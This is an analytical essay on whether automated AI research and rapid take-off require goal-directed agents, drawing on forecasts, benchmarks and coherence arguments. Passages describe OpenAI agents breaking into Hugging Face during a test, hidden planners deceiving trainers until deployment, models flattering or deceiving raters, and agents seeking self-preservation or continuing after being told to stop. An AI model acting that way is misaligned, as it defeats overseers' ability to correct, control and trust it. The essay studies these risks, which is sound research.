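AI research consists of many tasks, such as developing training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for better network designs and designing chips. Drexler points out that these tasks are only loosely connected and that none requires a system that can do everything. Developers can therefore automate them separately. For example, a program that finds better network designs might lead to a better coding model, which engineers might use to write faster training software. That software would speed up the next search for designs.

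Drexler argues that if AI can take over any given human task, it can also take over any task in AI research, and eventually all of them. Progress per hour of human effort would then have no obvious limit. People would gradually move from technical work to describing what they want and judging the results. This research might produce self-improving agents, but it would not require them.

Drexler also argues that AI research would speed up before anyone had built a self-improving agent. In the classic story, an AI learns to improve its own software and only later becomes able to take over the world. A system that can improve its own software can improve other software too, so its developers could use it in their ordinary research first. Drexler sees no practical reason for them to put the whole research process inside one agent, where they could no longer test and replace its parts.

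He later conceded that language models make general agents easier to build, but this weakens the argument only slightly. Developers may choose general agents for convenience, but the argument requires only that they could manage without them.

Coordination may be the hardest task to automate in this way, because it seems to require a system with a broad and lasting aim. It involves deciding which projects get computing power, noticing when a line of research has failed and combining results from different teams. Drexler would train components to direct resources towards productive projects, using people's assessments of the results as feedback. A system that divides this week's computing budget has a bounded task, even if the company's plans extend over years. Experiments can test how well a system makes such choices without a lasting aim.

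### Oversight outside the research loop

Drexler's claim that oversight need not slow this research depends on what role people play. If they participate in the research process itself, other work may have to wait for them. People can also guide the research by setting objectives and assessing results, or monitor it for danger, for example by tracking how it uses computing power and what the resulting systems can do.

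Suppose an automated system tests 1,000 changes to a training method every night. Requiring a person to approve each test would slow the process to a human pace. But a person could guide the research without delaying it by studying the best ten results in the morning and then adjusting how the system scores the next night's tests. Someone else could monitor the tests as they run and stop them if necessary.

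This arrangement relies on basic research having little direct effect on the world, since new algorithms do nothing until somebody builds an application with them. The separation between research and application is less clear than in 2019, because researchers now test agents that can run code and may reach the internet. For example, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

Monitoring also gets harder as research speeds up. If people take a week to notice a fault, research running at ten times its ordinary pace advances by the equivalent of ten weeks before they react. Keeping people outside the loop keeps the research fast, but they would have to find faults ten times as fast to be as safe as before.

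### A model of the feedback

A simple equation shows what determines the speed:

dA/dt = cAʳ

Here A is the ability of the best AI systems, c is the rate of progress when A = 1, and r measures how strongly better AI speeds up further progress. The exponent r combines effort and difficulty, the two quantities in Bostrom's equation. If doubling A multiplies research effort by 2ᵃ and makes the next improvement 2ᵇ times as hard to find, then r = a − b.

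The table gives values of A if it starts at 1 and c is 0.5 a year.

| r | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 3.9 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 2.25 | 3.06 | 3.90 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 2.72 | 4.48 | 7.03 |
| 1.5 | 1.78 | 4.00 | 16.0 | 1,600 |

If r = 1, A grows exponentially and doubles about every 17 months. If r is less than 1, A keeps growing but its percentage growth rate falls. With r = 0.5, the rate drops from 50% a year at the start to 25% when A reaches 4. If r is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and A becomes infinite after 1/((r − 1)c) years. With r = 1.5, this takes four years.

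Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) call this pattern hyperbolic growth in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond human level. They note that in finite systems, frictions usually slow growth long before the point where it would become infinite, producing an S-shaped curve. Nobody knows when growth would slow in AI research, and it might not happen until AI had far surpassed people.

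No term in the equation represents a goal. A better coding tool raises A whether it only responds to requests or follows its own plan, and c depends on the people, chips and money that go into research. Goal-free design makes research easier to stop. It would slow research that people want to continue only if goal-free systems were worse at research, which would lower c or r.

A required human step would have a larger effect. Suppose each round of improvement raises A by 10% and then waits a month for a person's review. A can then grow by a factor of at most 1.1¹², or about 3.1, in a year, whatever the value of r. This rules out hyperbolic growth, although tripling every year is still fast, and larger improvements per round would raise the limit. The limit no longer applies if a company lets rounds proceed without waiting for review.

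### Chips, algorithms and reinforcement learning

Research is only one source of AI progress. Genewein and colleagues combine three trends from roughly the past decade, none of which began with an AI system that had the goal of getting more computing power. Each year, a dollar has bought about 1.5 times as much computing, investment in hardware has grown about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given result to about a third. Together these trends multiply "effective compute" by 11.25 a year, which Genewein and colleagues round down to ten. A decade at that rate would multiply it by 10 billion.

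AI that speeds up research most directly affects algorithms. If algorithms made two years' progress in one, they would improve ninefold a year instead of threefold, and effective compute would grow by a factor of 33.75 a year. Each tenfold increase would then take about eight months instead of eleven. Overall growth would be less than twice as fast because chips and investment would grow no faster than before.

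The essay *My picture of the present in AI* similarly estimates that AI made engineers at AI companies about 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. It attributes perhaps 60–80% of progress to better algorithms and the rest to larger training runs and more data.

Algorithms may matter more than the DeepMind figures imply. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of about six each year. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in what models can do. Kaplan adds that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, but still regards computing power as perhaps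 the most important resource for AI research.

Some of these gains came from reinforcement learning, which designs such as Scientist AI restrict. Kaplan discusses pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of general ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 model but scored lower, at 137 to o3's 149.

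Epoch AI's index shows a similar difference. Since September 2024, reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems step by step, have raised the best scores by 14 points a year. Models without this training improved by 6 points a year.

A company that gave up reinforcement learning to keep its systems free of goals might therefore progress more slowly. The slowdown would come from weaker tools rather than the lack of a motive. The gap between 14 and 6 points is only a rough guide to the size of the effect, because Scientist AI would learn to reason about hidden causes by a different method.

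Reasoning models also show that AI progress can accelerate without AI contributing to the research, because people can invent a new training method that speeds it up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributes it to these models.

### Models that choose experiments

Choosing experiments well has much the same effect as having more chips. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this ability separately from the ability to carry experiments out. The tested model, called the Researcher, read a problem and described an experiment in words. A second model, which was the same in every test, wrote the code, ran it on a single H100 chip and reported the result. The Researcher then proposed another experiment. The software prevented the Researcher from running experiments itself.

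The test has eight problems from areas such as choosing training data and making models resist hostile prompts. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of chip time. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, who worked with the same coding model under the same limits. They compared 20 AI models with the best human attempt at each problem.

The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. At that rate, a result that took an expert 40 hours of chip time would take the model about 17. An attempt cost an average of $282 with the model and $9,123 with an expert. Among leading models, this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results has improved much more steadily, doubling every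 14.6 months over the whole period.

Separating the choice of experiments from the work of running them did not measurably reduce efficiency. Claude Opus 4.8 was 0.80 times as efficient as the experts when it did both jobs as a single agent and 0.84 times as efficient when it only chose the experiments, a difference well within the margin of error. However, the single agent cost about half as much, which gives companies a reason to prefer it.

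This supports Karnofsky's idea of separating calculation from action, but it does not show that a goal-free system can do research. The Researcher was trying to get the highest possible score and could pursue it through many experiments for up to 120 hours. The model that ran the experiments was also an agent. But people had set the aim, and the aim ended with the attempt, so the work did not require a lasting objective.

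Models have a smaller advantage, or none, on tasks closer to pure question answering. Jaffe and Sherburn asked several models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. Accurate predictions would let researchers skip many experiments. If a team had 100 ideas that each took 40 hours of chip time to test, and a predictor could reliably place the best idea among its top ten, the team could test only those ten, using 400 hours instead of 4,000. So far, models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of guessing that the score will be the same as last time and the best accuracy that random variation allows. On the current trend, they would close 90% of it by October 2030.

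In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to judge which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of the pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The estimated figure for human researchers was 77%.

One explanation is that models are good at research largely because they try things and learn from the results. A predictor could still be part of this process if ordinary code picked the most promising experiment, ran it and added the result to the data. The predictor would not need a goal, but the predictor and the code together would be searching for a higher score.

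The TasteVal problems are also easier than much real research, because each comes with a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of the problems, the efficiency of two models fell by about half, though with so few problems this could be chance. They also searched 540 of the models' submissions for new ideas and found only components that already existed in the literature. The same was true of the human experts' submissions, so this is weak evidence that models are less inventive than people.

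Jaffe and Sherburn then applied their results to an economic model by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, which calculates when AI research becomes self-sustaining. For that to happen in the model, each additional point on Epoch's index must increase research effort by roughly 15%. Cunningham's group had estimated an increase of only about 9%, but had not included the benefit of choosing better experiments. When that benefit is included and AI directs all the experiments, progress becomes self-sustaining under most of the group's assumptions about the extent to which better researchers speed up progress.

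The calculation has no term for the AI's goals, but its result depends heavily on how much of the work people still do. If a third of research spending still goes to human researchers, progress sustains itself only under the more favourable half of those assumptions. If experiments also take more than about 30% of spending, progress does not sustain itself at all.

### The speed-up at Anthropic and what forecasters make of it

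*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, looked for this feedback at Anthropic, a leading AI company. A small METR team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

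The estimate is uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and that it fell to 1.4 times when they included other companies' models. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the team found most informative.

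Much of the AI help at Anthropic comes from agents, and Anthropic cites a test in which Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours. But people direct this work, and the estimate does not assume that any agent has a lasting aim of its own. The evidence therefore supports Drexler's claim that research can accelerate without a self-improving agent, though it does not show that research could accelerate as much without agents that carry out long tasks.

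Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's figures to revise their forecasts for the AI Futures Project in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They calculate that AI now speeds up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7, which is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the group's earlier scenario of a rapid take-off. They all now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

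Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In the feedback equation, such compounding requires r to be greater than 1. A doubled growth rate is some evidence for that, because at r = 1 the rate would stay constant. But a company also gets a one-off gain when AI first takes over people's work, and a single measurement cannot separate that gain from compounding.

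The researcher Ege Erdil has argued that the transition will be slower. In an April 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he doubted that automating AI research would cause an intelligence explosion, because progress also depends on computing power and data. This disagreement is about how tightly those inputs limit research, not about whether AI has goals. A company would need chips and data whether it replaced its human researchers with one agent or with a large set of Drexler's services.

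### Measurements that could settle the question

LawZero, which is developing a leading goal-free design, presents its predictor as a way to accelerate science, so it expects the predictor to be good at research. An experiment like TasteVal could test this directly. Researchers could give the same problems to an autonomous agent and to a predictor trained without reinforcement learning, with ordinary code choosing experiments based on the predictor's estimates. If the predictor were nearly as efficient as the agent, goal-free design would do little to slow research. If the agent were ten times as efficient, a company that used only predictors would progress more slowly, but only for as long as it was willing to fall behind its competitors. LawZero already plans to compare small models trained on the same data and could include such a test.

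Measuring r would take longer. After one year, the highest and lowest values of A in the table differ by only about 14%, too little to distinguish the cases reliably. Repeated estimates of the growth rate would be more useful. If the rate kept rising as models improved, while computing power and staff grew steadily, r would probably be above 1. A one-off gain would level off instead. Such estimates may be hard to get, because *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the relevant abilities are also becoming harder to measure.

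Companies could provide some of the missing evidence. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee a company's AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Outsiders could use these figures to help track the feedback loop, but not to tell how far it depends on agents. For that, companies would have to report how much of the work agents completed on their own, and how much consisted of answers that a person or a fixed program then acted on.

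## Whether learning and interaction produce goals that nobody specified

A company that used only tools and predictors in its research could still end up with a self-improving agent if one of its systems developed a goal that nobody had specified. Some writers expect this because they think rational choice requires goals. Others point to how networks learn, or to what a system needs to cope with an unfamiliar world.

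### Coherent preferences

Omohundro's traveller wastes time circling between three cities. *Expected utility formalism* has a similar example, in which someone pays a cent to swap slices of pizza and ends up with the original slice. Both follow a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy is better in some way they care about and worse in none.

Yudkowsky developed such examples into a general argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). An agent can avoid dominated strategies by maximising expected utility. It assigns each outcome a number, called its utility. For each action, it multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results, then picks the action with the highest total. It would choose a 50% chance of utility 10, and otherwise 0, over a certain utility of 4, because the gamble's expected utility is 5.

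Omohundro argued that a highly intelligent system would tend to remove inconsistencies from its preferences. It would then look to people like a maximiser of expected utility, and a powerful maximiser with a slightly wrong utility function could do enormous harm. If this is right, no system can be both highly capable and free of goals.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), replied that every possible behaviour maximises some utility function. Take any policy, meaning a complete rule for what to do after each possible history. For a history h and an action a, define

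U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The policy scores 1,000 over 1,000 steps, and any other sequence of actions scores less. A robot that only twitches is therefore a perfect maximiser, and so is an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with "A". Nobody can exploit either, because neither has anything it wants to keep.

Shah argues that such a machine could even be intelligent. It might have an accurate model of the world but never use it to choose an action. Shah agrees that nobody would build this machine, but that is a fact about the people who build machines and does not follow from intelligence alone.

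A small error in a utility function of this kind also does little damage. If the function wrongly gives a 1 to a history in which somebody stubs a toe, the only harm is the stubbed toe. Errors become catastrophic when the function concerns something broad, such as whether people's experiences reflect reality. However, Shah expects most systems with an explicitly written utility function to be goal-directed, because a function that people can write down has to be fairly simple.

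### Pressure on preferences that already exist

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's logic but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) sets out such a connection in detail. Coherence could matter by making twitching robots less likely, even if it doesn't rule them out. Whether an agent is coherent depends on the preferences that actually produce its behaviour, which may differ from those an observer could invent to explain it.

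Grace imagines an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and later accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for less than the $5 membership offered. If the program is really trying to save money and get a good membership, these choices defeat its aims, and the program or its maker has a reason to change them, even though an observer could invent a utility function that fits all three.

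In another example, two couples sit in parked cars. One couple is happy there, while the other cannot agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Only the second couple has a conflict to resolve, and their car will probably drive off eventually.

Grace expects an agent to become more goal-directed as it corrects inconsistencies in its preferences. For example, an agent that sometimes treats a red ball as worth ten blue balls and sometimes as worth fifteen is more likely to settle on about twelve than to acquire an unrelated goal, such as riding dolphins. It then pursues balls more effectively because it wastes less effort. Real AI systems would probably start with ordinary preferences for things like money or clicks, and become better at getting them.

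Grace does not know how strong this pressure is. People still make inconsistent choices after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) concludes only that there is some pressure, provided the system is already at least slightly goal-directed.

Shah and Grace can therefore both be right. Pressure toward coherence may strengthen a weak goal, but it does not explain how a system without goals would get one. The spam filter that counts every spam message twice has a slight preference that this pressure could strengthen, whereas the evenly scored filter has none. Developers may still correct a system that has no preferences of its own. If an owner refuses to pay $13 for a red ball and the software buys one for $15, the owner will want to change the software. The change would make the software fit the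 owner's preferences better, but it need not give the software any preferences of its own.

What counts as a preference inside a machine is the hardest part of Grace's account to pin down. Grace suggests looking for a mechanism that favours certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. This is close to the definition of a goal-directed system, so the argument requires first settling whether a network has goals.

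### Whether any theorem requires a utility function

The philosopher Elliott Thornley, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), examined the theorems cited for the argument and found that none supports it. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that an agent's preferences fit the expected utility rule if and only if they satisfy four axioms. It does not show that an agent who breaks an axiom will follow a dominated strategy.

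Thornley mainly challenges the axiom of completeness, which requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. An indifferent person will choose whichever option comes with an extra dollar. But someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may be unable to rank them, even with a dollar added to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap.

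A gap seems to leave the person open to exploitation. They could trade the egg and a dollar for a choice between the album and the egg alone, then choose the egg and end up a dollar poorer. Thornley's solution is a policy of never choosing an option that is worse than one already turned down. Under this policy, a person who has given up the egg and the dollar may take the album but not the egg alone. If the agent can foresee the trades on offer and its strict preferences are transitive (whenever it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z), the policy never makes it act against a preference.

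One critic, in the discussion of *There are no coherence theorems*, objected that the same reasoning would imply there are no impossibility theorems about voting, since their assumptions do not always hold either. The disagreement is partly about the word "theorem". *Let's look for coherence theorems* states the disputed claim precisely (only expected utility maximisers avoid dominated strategies) and proves that it is false in general.

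Predictors do need another kind of coherence, between their probabilities. Someone who gives both rain and no rain a 60% chance would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains and 60 cents for one worth a dollar if it doesn't, spending $1.20 to get back exactly $1. Thornley notes that such arguments restrict only an agent's beliefs. Scientist AI's training for consistent probabilities could therefore make its predictor perfectly coherent in this sense without making it prefer either outcome.

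An agent that maximises utility can care about more than results. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* (2026) points out that a utility function can depend on the agent's whole history of actions. For example, a trading program could rank any history that includes fraud below every honest one. The post argues that agents with preferences about their own actions can in theory be as competitive as those that care only about profit.

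The philosopher Adam Bales suggests in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation* that modelling how an advanced AI makes decisions may matter less than finding out what goals, if any, it is likely to develop, which depends on its training.

### Planners that training might produce

Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019 that training can produce an inner optimizer, a process inside the network that searches for plans and ranks them by a standard of its own. Their main analogy is evolution. Natural selection favoured traits that helped our ancestors reproduce, yet it produced people who plan for many other things and use contraception.

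Their reason for expecting planners is that training cannot prepare a network separately for every situation. Suppose training can make P units of improvement in total, and the network will face N different situations. If training spends x units on building a general planner and divides the rest among the situations, the improvement in each is

(P − x)/N + f(x),

where f(x) is what the planner contributes to any situation it meets. Take P = 1,000 and a planner that costs 500 units and contributes 20. With ten situations, separate rules give 100 units each and the planner gives only 50 + 20 = 70. With 1,000 situations, separate rules give 1 unit and the planner gives 20.5. Hard, varied tasks therefore favour planning.

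A planner needs some standard for ranking plans, but training evaluates only the results. If every maze in training has a green door at its exit, a network that seeks exits and one that seeks green doors earn the same reward. Developers would not know which they had built until a green door appeared away from an exit.

Hubinger and colleagues discuss two ways to reduce the pressure on a network to learn planning. Developers can penalise slow computation, since searching takes time, or write the search into ordinary code so that the network has less need to learn it. Penalising slow computation works against designs that need a lot of reasoning, and a hand-coded search still requires a safe standard for judging the options it finds.

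The argument is also stronger for planning than for lasting goals. A predictor might search through possible explanations of a sentence, choose the next word and then stop. A goal lasts only if something carries it from one task to the next or makes it apply again in each one. Training on long projects, where early preparation is rewarded later, is more likely to produce such a goal than training on separate predictions.

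### Search inside a tool

According to Bostrom's 2014 book, a powerful search can cause problems even if the tool has no goal, because it returns whatever scores best on its criterion, including solutions its users never imagined. In one of Bostrom's examples, researchers used a search modelled on evolution to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The winning circuit was a crude radio. It used the tracks on its circuit board as an aerial and amplified signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory.

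That circuit was harmless, but a search for medical treatments could just as unexpectedly return a harmful plan. Yudkowsky had already warned that people may not understand a plan well enough to reject it.

Bostrom also worried about the search process itself. A sophisticated program might plan its own search, deciding which possibilities to explore first and what computing power to use. If it can consider plans that affect the outside world, one of the best might be to take over more computers or stop its users from interrupting it. It would then behave as an agent before it had shown its users any results.

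Drexler's limits on time and resources are the best reply to this second worry, provided that the program cannot exceed them. The radio also shows that what a search finds depends on where it tests its candidates. The researchers were testing physical circuits, so the circuits could use signals from nearby computers. A search confined to a simulation without those computers could not have found the radio, though it might have exploited an error in the simulation.

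### The predictor as a consequentialist

Some writers on AI safety forums argue that the best predictor would be a consequentialist, a system that considers a wide range of actions and takes the one that best serves its objective. If its objective were to predict what a camera will record, the most accurate strategy would be to seize the camera and show it a blank image forever.

Developers can avoid this by training the predictor only on past recordings, which it cannot change. The forum argument is that this is not enough, because a predictor already decides what to compute in ways that serve its accuracy. If it later became able to break into other computers, it would naturally use them for the same purpose. Yudkowsky gave much the same reason in 2008, and Cohen and Hutter's reply to him applies here too.

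Training on fixed data also works against such a planner. As porby explained, distorting one answer to help later ones only makes that answer worse, so training weakens whatever caused the distortion. Consequence invariance is meant to ensure that no reward makes up for the worse answer.

Defenders of the forum argument answer that a planner could hide its aim until training was over, as Hubinger and colleagues suggested. But training would also fail to correct a network that predicts perfectly in training and afterwards displays a picture of a paperclip or crashes. Good behaviour in training rules out none of these networks, so defenders need a separate reason to expect the planner.

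A hidden planner would also have to survive training while it was still immature. Suppose it mistook training for real use once in every million predictions. Over ten trillion predictions, it would make this error ten million times, and each error would worsen a prediction and give training a chance to weaken the planner. This makes a hidden planner less likely in a pure predictor but does not rule one out, because the planner could arise late or use the same parts of the network that make good predictions.

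### Imitation and approval

Training on rewards can create goals more directly. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), Bengio attributes the misbehaviour of recent AI agents to imitation of people and reinforcement learning, the two sources of hidden goals he named in his 80,000 Hours interview.

Developers use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason privately before answering, to complete tasks with software tools, and to behave in ways that people approve of. To train for approval, they have people score the model's replies or have another AI system predict the scores people would give. Approval is a vague target, and a model can gain it by flattering raters, deceiving them or withholding information from them. If raters approve of 60% of honest replies to bad business plans and 80% of flattering ones, training strengthens the model's tendency to flatter,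 even though no developer asked for it.

Bengio adds that a trained model keeps acting as if rewards were still coming. It may then pursue subgoals that would help it earn them, such as staying in operation or cooperating with other agents whose goals overlap with its own. This is Bostrom's instrumental convergence, except that the goal is learned rather than programmed.

A sceptic could reply that reward strengthens behaviour without giving the model a desire for reward. A model that flatters people may have only a habit of flattery. If it made a mistake that no compliment could excuse, a model with only the habit would still offer compliments, while one with the goal of winning approval might hide the mistake. Bengio avoids claims about inner desires by comparing the model to a plant "seeking" sunlight. This comparison is enough to predict behaviour similar to what was rewarded in training,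 but predicting new strategies requires evidence that the model works out the effects of its actions.

Bengio attributes goals that nobody specified to how companies train their models, not to intelligence as such, and he believes that a different kind of training could avoid them. His explanation is therefore a reason to try goal-free designs. It also sets a demanding standard for them, because a predictor trained on human text and then even slightly on users' approval would have both sources of such goals.

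### Open-ended intelligence

Researchers commonly define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In *Open Ended Intelligence*, Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) object that this definition takes the agent, its environment and its goal for granted, when a general theory should explain where they come from. They also argue that a theory cannot start with a universal goal that includes all others, because any action that served some of those goals would work against others.

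They propose that intelligence is the process by which agents form. They call this process *individuation*, a term from the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon. It begins with many different elements that affect one another without any plan. Some happen to interact more than others. If elements that have become coordinated then interact more often, they form groups that gradually acquire boundaries. In a crowd of people who speak different languages, for example, those who understand each other will keep talking and the rest will drift away.

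Some groups become self-sustaining, so that each part depends on others and helps to keep them going, as in a living cell. Such a group can count as an agent. It may replace its parts one at a time, changing little from one moment to the next but eventually becoming something very different. It can also join with other agents to form a larger one.

Weinbaum and Veitas measure how strongly a group has become integrated with

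I = (sum of the members' separate entropies) − (entropy of the whole group),

where entropy is the amount of uncertainty about a state, in bits. Two members that each switch at random between two states have an entropy of one bit apiece. If they are independent, the pair has two bits and I = 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. If they always match, the pair has one bit and I = 1.

The theory also requires variety of behaviour, or "operational complexity", which a group of identical members would lack. Weinbaum and Veitas write that this is highest when members are independent, but their formula gives independent members a score of zero, because it adds up the information that each part of the group shares with the rest. The formula therefore does not yet match their description, and they list better measures among the problems for future research.

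Goals appear late in this process. Weinbaum and Veitas compare values to a market price, which at first differs from stall to stall and settles as buyers and sellers exchange information. Once a value is stable, the agent acts to keep it within a range. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023), a paper on a software framework for building general AI, adds that self-organisation may later dissolve a goal and produce another.

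The theory therefore describes systems that make their own goals and are goal-free only in the weakest sense, that no programmer writes an objective into their code. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel writes in *Open-Ended Motivations* that observers can often identify such a system's goals in hindsight, but generally cannot predict them after the system has transformed itself. Weinbaum and Veitas admit that open-ended intelligence seems "difficult to be harnessed towards a useful purpose".

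It would also be a poor way to prevent a rapid take-off. According to Goertzel, most of what an open-ended intelligence does serves two aims, to survive as an individual and to turn itself into something beyond its present form. It may pursue the second by creating a successor that it only roughly understands, which then creates another. This resembles the chain of self-improvement in the classic argument, with the motive included in the definition of intelligence.

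Goertzel thinks no such system would cover the universe with paperclips, because doing so would destroy the system. In his view, a machine that did so would be a runaway physical process, like an atom bomb, rather than a general intelligence. But renaming the machine would not make it less dangerous, and a system could preserve itself while harming people.

The tendencies Drexler calls "tropisms" could arise through self-organisation among harmless AI services, and a reader can accept this point without accepting the whole theory.

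### Whether general intelligence needs its own drives

In *Bounded Alignment*, the engineer Ali Minai (2025) uses the example of animals to argue that a generally intelligent agent must motivate itself. Minai contrasts animals, which have drives such as hunger, curiosity and self-preservation, with passive systems like language models. Minai believes an agent without such drives could not succeed in a dangerous and changing world.

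Minai gives the example of a robot that works as a waiter or in a nursing home. No instructions could cover everything that might happen there, so the robot must invent subgoals, revise its plans and keep learning. Without these abilities, it would need constant supervision and be "worse than useless". But they would also let it deceive or disobey people, and years of learning could erase the values its makers gave it. Minai concludes that people can expect only "bounded alignment", in which an agent behaves acceptably almost all the time, the way well-behaved people and trained animals do.

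This conclusion comes partly from Minai's definition of general intelligence as an agent's ability to exploit its environment on its own behalf. A system that worked only on request would not qualify, however many problems it could solve. The evidence from animals is also weaker than it looks, because animals have to feed and protect themselves when nobody else reliably does, whereas a company can supply its software with electricity and repairs.

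The claim about usefulness does not depend on the definition, but it combines two abilities that designers may be able to separate. A nursing robot has to form new subgoals when a patient falls, but that doesn't mean it needs goals that outlast its shift. Its makers could also do the learning centrally, as in Drexler's example of self-driving cars. Minai's case is strongest where this is impossible, as with a machine that must work alone for years and learn as it goes.

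### Which premises can be tested

No experiment could test the claim that a capable system maximises some utility function, because Shah's construction makes it true of everything. Grace's claim is easier to test. Researchers could offer a model many pairs of options, count how often its choices form a cycle (choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A), and see whether further training makes them more consistent. They would also need to reword the options to check that the model was responding to the outcomes rather than the phrasing.

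Researchers could test the argument about inner optimizers by training similar networks on 10, 1,000 and 100,000 kinds of task and looking for planning in each network. They would then have to find out what any planning was aimed at, by putting the network in situations where different aims lead to different actions. For example, if a green door always marked the exit during training, they could move the exit elsewhere and see whether the network heads for the door or the exit.

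Researchers can separate the effects of Bengio's two sources of unspecified goals by training otherwise identical models with and without rewards for approval, and with and without human writing about self-preservation. They could test Minai's claim by giving the same unfamiliar job to a system with lasting drives and to one whose aims come from each request. Open-ended intelligence is further from being tested because Weinbaum and Veitas leave building a simulation to future work.

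The hardest premise to check is that a planner could behave well until people deploy it, because such a planner would pass an ordinary test just as a safe predictor would. Researchers could instead deliberately build a small planner of this kind, place it inside a predictor and continue training on fixed data. The forum argument would be much weaker if training reliably removed the planner. If the planner survived, developers would have to look for such processes inside the network.

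## What experiments show about goals in trained models

Researchers have begun to look for goals that nobody specified in real models. Most of their experiments measure a single behaviour, such as cheating on a test or continuing to work after being told to stop, and the same behaviour can have different causes.

Suppose a person tells an AI agent to stop work on a program, but the agent carries on until the program passes its tests. The agent may have a lasting goal, such as staying in operation, that it brings to every job. It may be pursuing this one task too hard, and have no aim left once the tests pass. Or it may be imitating a role, such as a disobedient machine from science fiction, because the situation resembles such a story. Only a lasting goal would give the agent a reason to improve itself or gather power between requests. The other two causes could still lead to serious harm,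 especially in a task that takes weeks.

### Base models and further-trained models

According to porby, training on fixed text gives a base model no reason to steer its writing towards passages that are easy to predict. Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) found a pattern that fits this in *Predicting vs. Acting*. They compared two families of base models, Llama 2 and OLMo, with versions that developers had trained further using people's judgments of their replies.

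Li and colleagues first compared how well the models predict real text, using a measure called perplexity. A perplexity of 10 means that predicting the next token is as uncertain as choosing among ten equally likely ones. The further-trained models consistently predicted worse than the base models they came from on nine collections of text, including news stories, encyclopedia articles and conversations with assistants. The gap remained after both kinds of model were given extra training on each collection.

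The further-trained models predicted their own writing better than the base models did. As they wrote, they gave the most probable token a probability of nearly 0.9 on average, compared with less than 0.7 for the base models. If that probability were exactly 0.9 for every token, a model would pick the most probable token 20 times in a row about 12% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% of the time if it were 0.7.

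Li and colleagues also collected 100 replies to each of 80 prompts. The most common phrase of about ten words appeared in an average of 60% of a further-trained model's replies to a prompt. Many replies contained several shared phrases in the same order, like the headings of an outline. The base model's replies had no such structure.

Their explanation is that an agent has to know roughly what it will do later, while a predictor has to preserve all the uncertainty in human writing. They suspect that no training method can fully avoid this trade-off, and suggest that a system that needs to both act and predict might combine a predictor with a separate agent.

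The base models could have made their own writing easier to predict, but they did so much less than the further-trained models. This is some evidence that learning to predict did not give the base models the goal of predicting well. Predictable writing is only weak evidence of a goal in the further-trained models, because writing can be predictable for other reasons, as a form letter is. The models are also old, and the largest had 70 billion parameters.

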